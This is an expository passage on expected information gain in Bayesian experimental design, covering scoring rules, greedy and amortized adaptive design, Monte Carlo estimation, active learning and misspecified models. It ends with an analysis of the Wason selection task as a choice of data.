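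But many pairs of experiments are not ordered. The halving question is more useful to someone who must say which half holds the coin, and the question about box 1 is more useful to someone who must say whether the coin is in box 1, so neither is a garbled copy of the other.

### Why a logarithm?

DeGroot proposed a family of uncertainty measures in 1962, and his *Changes in Utility as Information* sets out the reasoning. For any decision problem, let V be the expected payoff of the best act given one's current beliefs. V is always convex in those beliefs, and −V can serve as a measure of uncertainty. The value of an experiment is then the average V after it minus V before it. Conversely, every suitably regular convex function is the V of some decision problem, so someone who measures uncertainty without a decision in mind has, in effect, picked a decision problem.

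Entropy, the chance of a correct single guess and the variance of a numerical estimate all belong to the family. To illustrate variance, suppose the boxes are in a row and the inquirer names a point along it. The penalty is the square of the distance from that point to the coin, which averages 5.25 if they ask nothing. The table shows what truthful answers to four questions would achieve.

| Question | Expected information gain (bits) | Rise in the chance of a correct guess | Fall in the expected penalty |
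|---|---|---|---|
| "In the first four?" | 1 | 1/8 | 4 |
| "In an odd-numbered box?" | 1 | 1/8 | 0.25 |
| "In box 1?" | 0.544 | 1/8 | 1.75 |
| "In box 4?" | 0.544 | 1/8 | 0.04 |

Renumbering the boxes changes the penalty greatly but leaves the information gain the same. Asking whether the number is odd barely helps someone name a point in the row, and asking about box 1 is seven times as useful.

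The way gains add up over a sequence of questions does not justify the logarithm either. DeGroot proves that every measure in his family has this property, which Lindley and others had thought unique to Shannon's measure. Ginebra requires even less of a measure of the information in an experiment: it must be a real number, be zero when each outcome is equally probable under every hypothesis, and never be lower for an experiment than for its garbled copy. He decides against also requiring that the measure stay the same when the hypotheses are relabelled, as Lindley's does, arguing that this requirement loses its appeal when the unknown has a definite physical meaning, such as a position in a row.

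The statistician José Bernardo made a stronger case for the logarithm in 1979, which van Rooy explains with a weather forecaster. The forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and his client wants a payment rule that gives him a reason to report that figure. Suppose the client pays him the probability he announced for whatever happens. Announcing 70% then earns him 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while announcing certain rain earns him 0.7. Statisticians call a payment rule proper if people always maximize their expected payment by reporting their true beliefs. Many rules are proper, including the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between each probability and the truth (1 for what happened, 0 for what did not).

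Bernardo also required the payment to depend only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With more than two possible outcomes, the only proper rules that meet this condition are logarithmic. They pay A × log(*p*) plus a constant that may vary with the outcome, where *p* is the probability announced for the event that occurred and A is positive. An inquirer who gives every box 1/8 scores log₂(1/8) = −3 wherever the coin is, and one who has heard a truthful "yes" to the halving question scores −2. The expected improvement in score from asking a question is its expected information gain. Of the two ways of valuing a single answer, the improvement over the report already planned equals the KL divergence, and the change in expected score equals the fall in entropy.

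The extra condition suits a scientist who publishes a probability distribution for others to use. It is less convincing when near misses matter, as in the row of boxes. The logarithmic score also gives minus infinity to anyone who assigned the truth zero probability, but few practical mistakes are infinitely bad.

Bernardo's justification also assumes that the inquirer's model is right. If the witness is actually answering by coin toss, an inquirer who thinks him truthful expects to gain 1 bit but learns nothing. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, warn that when the model is wrong, expected information gain may favour experiments that only appear informative. They suppose that an opponent may distort the model by up to a set KL divergence, and choose the experiment that does best under the worst distortion. The experimenter also gives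 the data less weight when updating, by raising P(*a* | *h*) to a power between 0 and 1. This requires deciding beforehand how far to trust the model. At a power of 1 the method is Lindley's, and as the power approaches 0, so does the expected gain from every experiment.

### When the use is unknown

People often gather information before they know how they will use it, so they have no payoff to calculate. Information gain is a reasonable substitute if they will have more chances to ask or many different uses for the answer. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, and the inquirer can ask two yes-or-no questions before making one guess. Halving the possibilities with each question leaves two boxes and a 1/2 chance of winning. Asking first whether the prize is in box 1 gives at most a 3/8 chance. The first halving question provides 0.456 bits more than the question about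 box 1. That extra information would not improve the chance of winning if the inquirer had to guess immediately, but it does when there is a second question.

In repeated gambling, the number of bits a question provides is exactly what counts. Van Rooy notes that Bernardo's result is closely related to one that John Kelly published in 1956. Suppose a bettor can stake money on any of the eight boxes and receives eight times the stake on the right one. After a truthful answer to the halving question, the bettor splits all their money equally among the four remaining boxes and is sure to double it. After the question about box 1, they have one chance in eight of multiplying their money by 8, and otherwise they spread it equally over the other seven boxes and multiply it by 8/7. The average multiplier is 2 for both questions. But if the bettor keeps reinvesting the winnings, their long-run growth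 depends on the average base-2 logarithm of the multiplier. This is 1 for the halving question and 0.544 for the other, so the bettor gains one doubling for each bit of information.

Without repetition of this kind, the substitution is harder to defend. An inquirer with a rough idea of the possible uses could list them, give each a probability and average the value of information over the list. The result would be a valid measure by Ginebra's definition, but there is no reason to expect it to match Lindley's. Information gain misleads most when some of the possible mistakes are much worse than others. Someone holding an unfamiliar mushroom gains at most 1 bit by learning whether it is poisonous, and could gain as much by learning whether it has an even number of gills.

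### Knowledge for its own sake

Good's theorem gives a reason to seek an answer only if it could affect a decision, yet people also seek answers that could not. Several philosophers argue that this is rational because beliefs have value apart from their uses. *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning* (Myrvold, 2010) distinguishes this epistemic value from the value of accepting a hypothesis, which earlier discussions had considered. A person who is 90% sure of something true is in a better state than one who is 60% sure, even if neither accepts it outright.

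Epistemic value is usually measured with a strictly proper score, under which one's own probabilities always have a higher expected score than any others. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that, for a given experiment, someone who wants the highest expected score should plan to update by Bayes' rule. Pettigrew credits Graham Oddie with showing in 1997 that the expected epistemic value of performing the experiment, if it is free, is never negative, and is positive if the evidence might change one's beliefs. This goes further than Good's theorem, in which evidence has value only if it could change what one does.

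An agent can prefer their present beliefs to any other fixed set and still have a reason to seek information. A plan to look and then update leads to different beliefs depending on what the agent finds, and the agent can prefer that plan to every fixed set, including their present one.

As with practical value, the guarantee holds only in expectation. Pettigrew imagines someone who gives sun a probability of 10%, wind 40% and rain 50%. It is sunny, but the person learns only that it is not raining, so their probability for sun rises to 20% and for wind to 80%. Their Brier score falls from 0.593 to 0.573, on a scale where 1 is perfect, because most of the probability taken from rain goes to wind, which is also false. Their logarithmic score over the three kinds of weather improves, because the probability of the truth doubles. A true answer that only rules out possibilities can never lower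 the probability of the truth, so it never lowers the logarithmic score.

This reasoning will not persuade someone who does not care whether their beliefs are accurate, and even people who do care may care more about some subjects than others. Pettigrew compares learning the number of blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn with learning something about the fundamental nature of reality. The score can reflect a preference for a small improvement in beliefs about reality over a large one in beliefs about the lawn if propositions about reality get more weight. But the weights have to come from the person, so the theory cannot explain why someone is curious about one subject and not another.

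Even on these terms, free evidence is not always worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a 2020 result by Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow that risk-averse agents should sometimes decline to investigate on purely epistemic grounds. And when looking improves an agent's beliefs but harms their prospects, the two kinds of value have to be weighed against each other. Pettigrew's example is a twelve-hour version of the dial. For someone who starts with no idea of the time, a glance improves their expected Brier score but ensures that they will lose a bet on whether the hour is odd or even. Whether they should look depends on how much they value the extra accuracy compared with what they would lose on the bet.

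## Choosing a series of experiments and computing the measure

An inquirer who can run several experiments can choose each one after seeing the results of those before it. The usual method is to calculate the expected information gain of every available experiment, run the one with the highest, update by Bayes' rule, and repeat with the posterior as the new prior. This method is called greedy because each choice is based only on the expected gain from the next experiment.

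With eight boxes and a truthful witness, the loop halves the number of possible boxes with each question and finds the coin in three questions. Adapting to the answers brings no advantage here, because three questions written down in advance ("in the first four?", "in box 1, 2, 5 or 6?", "in an odd-numbered box?") would also find the coin every time.

Adapting matters more when the available questions are narrower. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) compares the advantage of adapting to that of binary search over checking items in order. Suppose a filter has ranked 1,000 emails by how suspicious they look, and everything above some unknown point in the ranking is spam. There are 1,001 possible cut-off points. The greedy program always asks a person to label the email in the middle of the remaining range, so it finds the right cut-off with at most 10 labels. Ten labels chosen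 in advance would leave about 91 possible cut-offs, and labelling emails in random order would take about 667 labels on average.

### Two coins under two cups

Greedy choice can fail when experiments are useful only in combination. Two fair coins have been tossed and hidden under separate cups, and the inquirer wants to know only whether they match. The inquirer can look under a cup, or ask a witness who is right about the match 70% of the time and whose errors are independent.

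Looking under one cup gains 0 bits about whether the coins match, because the other coin is still as likely to match as not. Looking under both gains 1 bit. The witness's first answer gains 0.12 bits and the second gains 0.10. A greedy inquirer therefore keeps questioning the witness, since looking under one cup never has a positive gain. Becoming 99% sure this way takes 14.8 questions on average, while looking under both cups would settle the question in two steps.

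One remedy is to seek information about the whole arrangement of the coins, which has four possibilities. Each look then gains 1 bit, and the greedy inquirer lifts both cups. But in other problems this can waste questions. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, give an example that carries over to the eight boxes. The inquirer wants to know only whether the coin is in box 8 and may ask only about single boxes. All eight questions are equally informative about where the coin is, so a program trying to locate it might start at box 1 and work upwards. It would need 4.375 questions on average, although one question about box 8 would be enough.

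Their own method avoids both mistakes. It draws a line between every two hypotheses that would give different answers to the inquirer's question, and weights the line by the product of their probabilities. A result cuts a line if it rules out the hypothesis at either end, and the method picks the experiment with the highest expected weight of cut lines. For the cups, four lines join the two matching arrangements to the two non-matching ones. One look cuts three of them, so the method assigns value to the first look even though it gives no information about whether the cups match.

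*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) describes a practical case with the same structure. A doctor wants to choose a treatment, and the results of medical tests are independent given the patient's condition but not given the best treatment, because several conditions may call for the same one. A greedy search for information about the treatment can then do arbitrarily badly. The paper extends the method of cutting lines to unreliable tests by reducing a line's weight where an error-free result would have cut it.

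### How close greedy choice comes to the best plan

Finding the best adaptive plan is NP-hard in general, which means roughly that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. In practice, it therefore matters how much worse a greedy plan does than the best one.

Golovin and colleagues show that when answers are truthful, greedy choice takes on average at most ln(1/*p*) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where *p* is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For the eight boxes this factor is 3.08, which allows up to 9.2 questions, though the greedy inquirer needs only three. For a million equally likely hypotheses it is 14.8. The bound is loose, but it is NP-hard to find a plan whose number of questions, relative to the best plan's, grows more slowly than the bound.

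The proof depends on a property that Golovin and Krause call adaptive submodularity. It is a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a given experiment never rises as results come in, whatever those results are. If a measure of benefit has this property, and no experiment has a negative expected benefit, then greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of what the best adaptive plan achieves in the same number of steps. A greedy inquirer who takes twice as many steps as the best plan gets at least 86% of its benefit. If each choice is only guaranteed to be half as good as the best available, the guaranteed minimum for equal numbers of steps falls to 39%.

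Golovin and Krause prove the property for the total probability of the hypotheses that the answers have eliminated. With truthful yes-or-no answers, the question that eliminates the most probability on average also gains the most information, so the guarantee covers information gain too. It doesn't cover information gain when answers are unreliable. For example, with the witness who is right 90% of the time, repeating the question after one "yes" is worth 0.211 bits, but a "no" the second time raises the value of asking again to 0.531 bits.

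Greedy choice still has some weaker guarantees. *BALAR* (2026), which describes a program that chooses both what to ask and whom to ask, proves that greedy choice obtains at least 63% as much information as the best fixed set of the same number of questions. The proof requires the answers to be independent given the unknown, a condition the two coins don't meet, and it doesn't compare greedy choice with the best adaptive plan. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) finds that greedy choice is close to the best even under persistent noise, where repeating a question repeats the same error, provided the noise leaves the outcomes under different hypotheses sufficiently distinct. If it doesn't, greedy choice fails to pick informative tests.

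### A probability inside a logarithm

So far the gains have been easy to calculate because there are few hypotheses and few answers. The formula for expected information gain averages the logarithm of P(*a* | *h*) / P(*a*). The numerator usually comes directly from the model. The denominator is the predictive probability, the chance of the outcome averaged over every hypothesis. With eight boxes this is a sum of eight terms, but for a model of an epidemic or a chemical reaction with a dozen unknown rates, it is an integral over all possible combinations of those rates, which generally has no exact solution.

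The standard approach is nested Monte Carlo. A program draws *N* hypotheses from the prior and simulates one outcome from each. For every simulated outcome it draws *M* fresh hypotheses, *h*′, and uses them to estimate the predictive probability:

EIG ≈ (1/*N*) Σ log₂ [ P(*a* | *h*) / ((1/*M*) Σ P(*a* | *h*′)) ]

The inner average is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because the logarithm falls more for an underestimate than it rises for an equal overestimate. Because the logarithm is subtracted, the result is too high on average. For example, asking the 90% witness the halving question is worth 0.531 bits. With *M* = 1, the estimate averages 1.27 bits, more than the 1 bit there is to learn. With *M* = 100, it averages 0.536 bits.

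The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*M* and the variance in proportion to 1/*N*, where *M* is the number of inner draws and *N* the number of outer draws. The work grows with *N* × *M*. Halving the typical error therefore takes twice as many inner draws and four times as many outer draws, which is eight times the work. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto, 2019) reports that the work needed for a typical error of ε grows in proportion to ε⁻³. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times the work, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

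Their multilevel method recovers the ordinary rate, ε⁻², under a condition on the model. It makes most of its estimates with a small inner sample and corrects them with a few estimates that use larger inner samples. Each correction compares the estimate from a whole inner sample with the average of the estimates from its two halves. Because both use the same draws, most of the random error cancels, so a few corrections are enough.

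Variational methods avoid repeating the inner average. The program fits a single function *q*(*a*) to simulated outcomes and uses it wherever the formula needs P(*a*), so the computation for fitting is added to the computation for averaging instead of multiplying it. Rainforth and colleagues explain that an imperfect *q* always gives too high a value, so the program can improve *q* by lowering the value. Fitting an approximate posterior instead gives a value that is always too low. This is more convenient for design because the program can raise the value by adjusting the approximation and the experiment at the same time. If it raised an upper bound, it might choose an experiment whose value was high only because the bound was loose.

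Nested Monte Carlo also produces a lower bound if the inner average is changed to include the hypothesis that generated the outcome. For the 90% witness, with one other draw, this gives 0.27 bits on average. But with *L* other draws the bound cannot exceed log₂(*L* + 1) bits, so showing a gain of 20 bits takes about a million draws.

Engineers have used such bounds when each simulation takes a lot of computation. Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali (2015), in *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound*, chose five points for measuring pollution around leaking storage tanks, to learn how easily fluid moves through the soil. Their bound needs far fewer simulations than the nested estimate for the same accuracy. They also replaced the simulator with a polynomial approximation. The best points for a lower bound may not be the best for the gain itself, and they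 checked for this on a toy problem before applying the method to the site.

Noise in the estimates also causes problems when a program searches for the best design, because the design with the highest estimate may have scored well by chance. In tests by Abdulsamad and colleagues on a regression with ten unknowns, an ordinary search fell short of the best possible value by 0.327 on average with 16 outer draws and by 0.282 with 256. A search that spread its choice over a range of designs, and was penalized for concentrating on a few, fell short by 0.077 with 16 draws and 0.018 with 256.

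### Policies trained in advance

Even with a good estimate, the adaptive loop has to update the posterior and search for a new design after every result. This is too slow for a survey, where a respondent is waiting for the next question. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) moves the computation to before the experiment by training a neural network that takes in the experiments and outcomes so far and returns the next experiment to run.

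Training uses only simulations. The program draws a hypothesis from the prior, has the network choose an experiment, simulates the outcome, feeds it back to the network, and repeats this until the last step. It then computes a lower bound on the information gained from the whole series and adjusts the network to raise that bound. This doesn't require computing a posterior. Because training targets the total gain, the network can learn to choose a less informative first experiment when that makes later ones more informative.

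In one test, the network had two measurements to find a hidden source on a line, with a bell-curve prior centred on zero. The greedy first choice is to measure at zero, but signal strength depends only on distance from the source, so a reading there cannot reveal which side the source is on. The trained network measured at about −0.4 instead and gained more information in total.

A larger test had two hidden sources in a plane and 30 measurements. The network first explored in a spiral, then took several readings close together once it had found a strong signal. It made all 30 choices in 0.05 seconds, while a greedy method that recomputed everything at each step took 8,963 seconds (about two and a half hours). The network also gained more information, at least 10.9 units compared with at most 9.1 for the greedy method. Foster and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from planning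 ahead and partly from errors in the greedy method's approximate posteriors.

They also tried a psychology task that measures how steeply a person discounts future rewards by asking questions such as "£90 today, or £100 in 30 days?" Each method could ask 20 questions.

| Method of choosing the 20 questions | Information gained (lower bound) | Computing time during the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed list | 1.86 | none |
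| Fixed list optimised for information | 2.52 | none |
| Adaptive rule made for this task | 3.50 | 0.09 seconds |
| Greedy information gain | 4.45 | 25 seconds |
| Trained network | 5.02 | 0.09 seconds |

The network gained 2.7 times as much information as the standard list from the same number of questions. Foster and colleagues did not measure how many fewer questions an experimenter would need, and they used simulated participants whose answers followed the same model used to choose the questions. The advantage varies with the problem. In a task that involved choosing when to make only four observations of a spreading infection, the network gained 2.11 units of information and an optimised fixed plan gained 2.02.

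*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites later methods that build on this idea, such as ALINE and JADAI, which learn jointly to choose experiments and to draw inferences from the results.

### Choosing data for a learning program

In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label. David MacKay's 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* treats this choice as a problem of information gain. The unknowns are the values of the program's own parameters, and each experiment is a request for a label.

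*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced the version now in common use, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the predictions made under each possible setting of the parameters. Suppose a program is learning to recognise cats. For a blurred photograph, every plausible setting gives a 50% chance of a cat. The average prediction and each separate prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 0. For a photograph of an unusual breed, half the settings give 99% and the other half 1%. The average prediction is again 50%, but each separate prediction is nearly certain, so the score is 0.92 bits. Choosing the photograph with the least certain average prediction would not separate the two, since both averages are 50%. BALD selects the unusual breed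 because the settings disagree about it, and a label will show which are wrong.

This is the third of Lindley's formulas, the entropy of the answer minus the noise. It suits classification because a label has only a few possible values, so the program can sum over them directly without a nested estimate. For large neural networks, the difficulty is obtaining a range of plausible settings. A common shortcut, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of one network on each run and treats the runs as different settings. *BALD-SAM* (2026) applies the score to image segmentation, to choose where in a picture to prompt the model next.

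*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that information about parameters is often the wrong target. People usually want good predictions, and a program can be very uncertain about parameters that hardly affect the predictions people will ask for. BALD also does not take into account which inputs people will want predictions for.

For the experimenter fitting a straight line, for example, a measurement at the end of the range gives more information about the line as a whole than one at zero. But if the experimenter only needs to predict the height at zero, a measurement there gives 0.5 bits about that height, while one at the end gives 0.29. The experimenter can instead calculate the information gained about the prediction, but must then specify in advance which predictions matter.

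### When the model is wrong

All these methods use a model to choose the data that the same model will learn from. MacKay warned in the same 1992 paper that his criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, and that this might be their main weakness.

If an experimenter assumes the relationship is a straight line, the most informative places to measure are the two ends of the range, whatever the prior. Suppose the true relationship is a curve, height = *x*², with *x* from −1 to 1. The average height at both ends is 1. After 50 measurements at each end, the experimenter will typically conclude that the line is flat and estimate its height at *x* = 0 as 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true height there is 0, nearly ten standard deviations away. More data would make the experimenter more confident of the wrong answer, because following the rule would never lead to a measurement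 in the middle. Spreading the 100 measurements evenly would have revealed the curve.

Rainforth and colleagues call such failures catastrophic, and say that adaptive programs occasionally get stuck repeating similar experiments. A Bayesian model represents uncertainty about which of its hypotheses is true, but not the possibility that all of them are false. In theory, another analyst could later fit a correct model to the same data without being misled by how the experimenter chose the experiments, but in this case the data contain almost no information about the curve.

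The maximin method of Abdulsamad and colleagues chooses experiments as if an opponent will distort the model. For small distortions, this amounts to taking the expected information gain and subtracting a penalty proportional to how much the gain varies from one outcome to another. The method can therefore prefer an experiment that usually reveals a little over one that occasionally reveals a lot.

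One test of the robust method simulated an A/B test, in which an experimenter divides 100 people between two versions of something and estimates each version's success rate. The actual results varied more than the model assumed. The standard method assigned 41 people to the first version and had a typical error of 0.106. The robust method, with the evidence raised to the power 0.147, assigned everyone to the second version and relied on the prior to estimate the first version's success rate. Its typical error was 0.071, a third lower.

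Part of this improvement came from the more cautious updating rather than the choice of experiment. With random designs, weakening the evidence reduced the error from 0.109 to 0.090. In a second test, which fitted a straight line to data with more outliers than the model expected, the robust designs barely helped, with an error of 0.247 compared with 0.257 for the standard method. Too much caution can also increase the error. In the A/B test, a power of 0.011 gave an error of 0.120, worse than the standard method's.

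## Wason's card task as a choice of data

A program can be written to choose data by information gain, but experiments are needed to find out whether people choose evidence in a similar way. The experiment psychologists have argued about most is the selection task, a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

The experimenter lays out four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and explains that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants then read a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and say which cards they would need to turn over to find out whether it is true. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break this rule, so the logically correct choice is A, which could have an odd number behind it, and 7, which could have a vowel. Nothing behind the 2 could break the rule, because the rule allows an even number to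 go with any letter.

Psychologists write the rule as "if p, then q", which makes A the p card, K the not-p card, 2 the q card and 7 the not-q card. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) reports that only 4% of people in early studies chose p and not-q, while 46% chose p and q, and 33% chose p alone. Karl Popper had argued that scientists should look only for evidence that could refute a hypothesis, and by that standard nearly everyone chose the wrong cards.

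### Two hypotheses about the cards

Oaksford and Chater proposed that people treat the puzzle as a choice among four experiments. In their account, participants take the cards as a sample from a larger population and want to know whether the rule holds there, so that every p comes with a q, or whether p and q are independent. If the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the participant starts with 1 bit of uncertainty.

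The model also needs the probability that a card has p and the probability that a card without p has q. Each has the same value under both hypotheses, because the rule makes no claim about cards without p. Suppose they are 0.1 and 0.2.

If the rule holds, the p card always has a q behind it. If p and q are independent, it has a q with probability 0.2. A participant who starts with a 0.5 belief in the rule therefore expects a q with probability 0.6. Finding one would raise that belief to 0.83, leaving 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Finding a not-q, which has probability 0.4, would refute the rule and leave no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.39 bits, down from 1 bit, so turning the card gives an expected gain of 0.61 bits.

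The q card has a p behind it with probability 0.357 if the rule holds and 0.1 if it doesn't. Finding a p would raise belief in the rule to 0.78, and finding a not-p would lower it to 0.42. The average gain is 0.071 bits. The not-q card could refute the rule, but the chance of finding a p behind it is only 0.05. Otherwise belief in the rule rises only to 0.53, and the gain averages 0.052 bits. The not-p card is equally likely to have a q behind it under both hypotheses, so turning it over provides no information about the rule.

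The table compares these gains with people's choices in 34 versions of the puzzle, which Oaksford and Chater collected from 13 studies with 845 participants. The last column gives the gains when both probabilities are 0.5.

| Card | Share of people who chose it | Gain in bits (probabilities 0.1 and 0.2) | Gain in bits (both 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (A) | 89% | 0.610 | 0.311 |
| q (2) | 62% | 0.071 | 0.021 |
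| not-q (7) | 25% | 0.052 | 0.311 |
| not-p (K) | 16% | 0 | 0 |

When p and q are rare, ranking the cards by information gain matches people's order of preference. When they are common, the not-q card is as informative as the p card, and the q card gives very little information. The prior probability of the rule hardly matters, since changing it rescales the gains without changing their order. So the explanation depends on people treating p and q as rare.

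The margin is thin, since with p at 0.1, raising the other probability from 0.2 to 0.25 puts not-q ahead of q, by 0.052 bits to 0.050. The vowel rule doesn't satisfy the assumption if one takes the cards at face value. Five letters in 26 are vowels and half of all numbers are even, which makes not-q worth 0.104 bits and q only 0.016. A rule about the letter A and the digit 2 fits better, with 0.090 bits for q and 0.020 for not-q. Oaksford and Chater reply in *Optimal data selection*, their 2003 review of the debate, that participants rarely know what population the cards come from, and so rely on what they know about rules in general.

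### Evidence that p and q are usually rare

In everyday life, the assumption that the properties in a rule are rare is often right. Oaksford and Chater give the example of testing whether eating tripe makes people sick. Asking a tripe eater how they feel is useful, and so is asking a sick person what they ate. Asking a healthy person what they ate is usually a waste of time, because most people haven't eaten tripe. They add that useful words pick out small classes. Very few things are tables, cars or gorillas, and a word that applied to most things would reveal little about any of them.

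People also seem to expect rules to be about rare things. Craig McKenzie and colleagues showed participants data on students' test scores and their admission to a selective university. When only one student had a high score and only that student was admitted, participants preferred to write the rule as "if applicants have high SAT scores, they will be accepted". When most students were admitted and few had low scores, participants preferred the equally valid rule about low scores and rejection. The main rival explanation of people's card choices, by the psychologist Jonathan Evans, is that they simply pick the cards that the rule mentions. If speakers usually mention rare cases, picking those cards is also a good way to seek information.

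But such a habit would produce the same choices whatever the probabilities were, so experimenters have to vary the probabilities to find out whether people respond to them.

### What happens when the probabilities change

In 1994, Kris Kirby varied how common p was, using cards with a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side and a plus or minus sign on the other. One rule was that a 0 goes with a plus, and another was that any number from 1 to 1,000 does, so p was either very rare or nearly certain. Choices of the not-q card rose from 49% when p was rare to 73% when it was common, and choices of the p card fell from 78% to 55%. Kirby's own theory, in which people look only for violations, predicted the change for not-q but not the change for p, whereas information gain predicts both.

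To get this fit, however, Oaksford and Chater had to assume that people thought q exactly as likely as p. They also took the stated error rate of the computer that printed the cards as the probability that the rule was false. In one experiment Kirby had put the error rate at 10%, but they used 1% because they considered 10% unreasonably high for a computer.

A simpler version of the task offers only q and not-q cards. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird told participants that a set of shapes had 15 black and 15 white ones, and asked them to test whether all the triangles were black. Every participant inspected all 15 white shapes. Half the shapes were black, so q was not rare, and people looked for violations. Oaksford, Chater and colleagues (1997), in *Optimal Data Selection in the Reduced Array Selection Task (RAST)*, varied the proportion of q cards. As that proportion rose, participants chose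 more not-q cards and fewer q cards. They might just have been drawing from the smaller stack, so in a later experiment the experimenter dealt ten cards from each pack, and the result was the same.

The evidence from the full four-card puzzle is more mixed. Oaksford and Chater describe a 1999 series of experiments that used rules such as "if a person is a politician then they are privately educated". In the first experiment, the trends were in the predicted direction, but people never chose the not-q card more often than the q card. The second included the rule that Conservative members of parliament vote Labour, and the results in two of the four conditions were the reverse of the prediction. The model fitted these results only after the experimenters changed the rival hypothesis from "p and q are independent" to the opposite of the rule.

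Klaus Oberauer and colleagues ran three experiments in 1999, found the predicted trends only in the first, and concluded that the theory does not explain the task. Oaksford and Chater point out that participants in the other two learned the proportions in a pack of 1,000 cards, but the four test cards came from a small random sample of that pack, and the sample's proportions might have differed. Oaksford and Wakefield repeated the third experiment without the intermediate sample, showed participants 40 cards one at a time so that they could see how common each kind was, and found the predicted effects. This is good evidence that probabilities can matter, though the size of the effect is harder to predict. To match people's choices, Oaksford and Wakefield had to average the probabilities that participants reported with those reported for a rule about rare things, as if participants still expected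 rarity despite what they had just seen.

### Disputes over the measure and the hypotheses

Evans and David Over objected in 1996 that the measure was the wrong standard for good reasoning. They preferred the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which I. J. Good had used. Oaksford and Chater (1996), in *Rational explanation of the selection task*, answered that an equivalent measure, such as expected KL divergence, meets the objection. Expected KL divergence gives each card the same value as the original measure does.

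Evans and Over also argued that the model could not explain Kirby's data. His participants knew that the computer made mistakes, so a rule without exceptions was false before anyone turned a card. Oaksford and Chater accepted this and added a 0.1 chance of exceptions to the model.

Donald Laming, another critic, thought that the model's description of the rule had been chosen to fit the data by giving the not-p card zero gain. The revised model gives q the same overall probability under both hypotheses, which raises the not-p card's gain above zero. When p has probability 0.1 and q has probability 0.2, the gains are 0.397 bits for p, 0.118 for q, 0.029 for not-q and 0.008 for not-p, so the order of the cards is unchanged. When both probabilities are 0.5, all four cards have a gain of 0.147 bits, so the reversal in the table no longer occurs there. It does occur when p has probability 0.2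 and q has probability 0.5, where the gain is 0.047 for not-q and 0.023 for q.

Laming's most serious objection concerned the question that participants were answering. In the original version, according to Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) in *The Wason Selection Task*, they had to find out whether the rule was true of the four cards in front of them. Taken literally, that question makes the q card useless, because nothing behind it could make the rule false of these four. Turning p and not-q is enough to find out whether the rule is true, so information gain then agrees with logic, and most participants are wrong by both standards.

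Oaksford and Chater reply that no serious scientific hypothesis is about four objects, and that people do not naturally use "if" for such small sets. When Paolo Legrenzi let 30 people see both sides of the four cards and describe them, only one used a conditional. Oaksford and Chater also argue that, since people don't choose p and not-q, they can't be reading the rule as a claim about only the four cards. This argument is circular, because it assumes that people give a rational answer to whatever question they have in mind.

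Karl Christoph Klauer argued in 1999 that choosing cards by information gain is not the best policy for Bayesian hypothesis testing. A tester who must finally accept or reject the rule, and who incurs a loss for each mistake, should choose cards to minimize expected loss, and information gain ignores losses. Chater and Oaksford answered that both approaches are legitimate, but that most versions of the puzzle don't specify any losses.

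If costs matter, people who doubt the rule should choose not-q more often than people who believe it, whereas information gain predicts no difference. David Green and Over found that 55.3% chose not-q when they believed the rule and 54.9% when they disbelieved it, and two later experiments also found little or no difference. These results fit information gain better. In the ordinary puzzle, Klauer's models make much the same predictions as Oaksford and Chater's, so his criticism is mainly about whether the choices are optimal.

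Payoffs matter when people must enforce a rule instead of testing it. When asked to check for violations of "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19", most people correctly pick the beer drinker and the underage person. Oaksford and Chater explain such cases with a separate theory, in which people maximise expected payoff.

### Explanation or fit

The revised model uses a formula by Masasi Hattori to turn information gains into the percentage of people who will choose each card. Hattori estimated the formula's two constants from earlier results on the same puzzle. Oaksford and Chater chose the probabilities of p and q that best fitted each of the 34 experiments. These averaged 0.22 for p and 0.27 for q. With those averages, the formula predicts that 91% of people will choose p, 62% q, 19% not-q and 14% not-p. The actual figures were 89%, 62%, 25% and 16%.

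The fit is close, but the model has two adjustable numbers per experiment and only four percentages to match. The fitted values are more persuasive because they are low, as the theory requires, and nearly equal the 0.25 and 0.27 that John Anderson had inferred from a different task, in which people judged causes and effects.

Oaksford and Chater also fitted a model representing theories in which people reason logically but incompletely. It fit the 34 experiments somewhat worse than the information-gain model did, and it was statistically rejected on the data as a whole. When the rules included negations, such as "if there is an A, there is not a 2", the two models fit almost equally well and both were rejected.

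Ragni and colleagues analysed 228 experiments, 104 of which used abstract rules like Wason's. In those 104, among the four combinations that researchers usually report, 39% of choices were p and q, 36% were p alone, 19% were p and not-q, and 5% were p, q and not-q. The correct answer, p and not-q, was thus more common than the original 4%.

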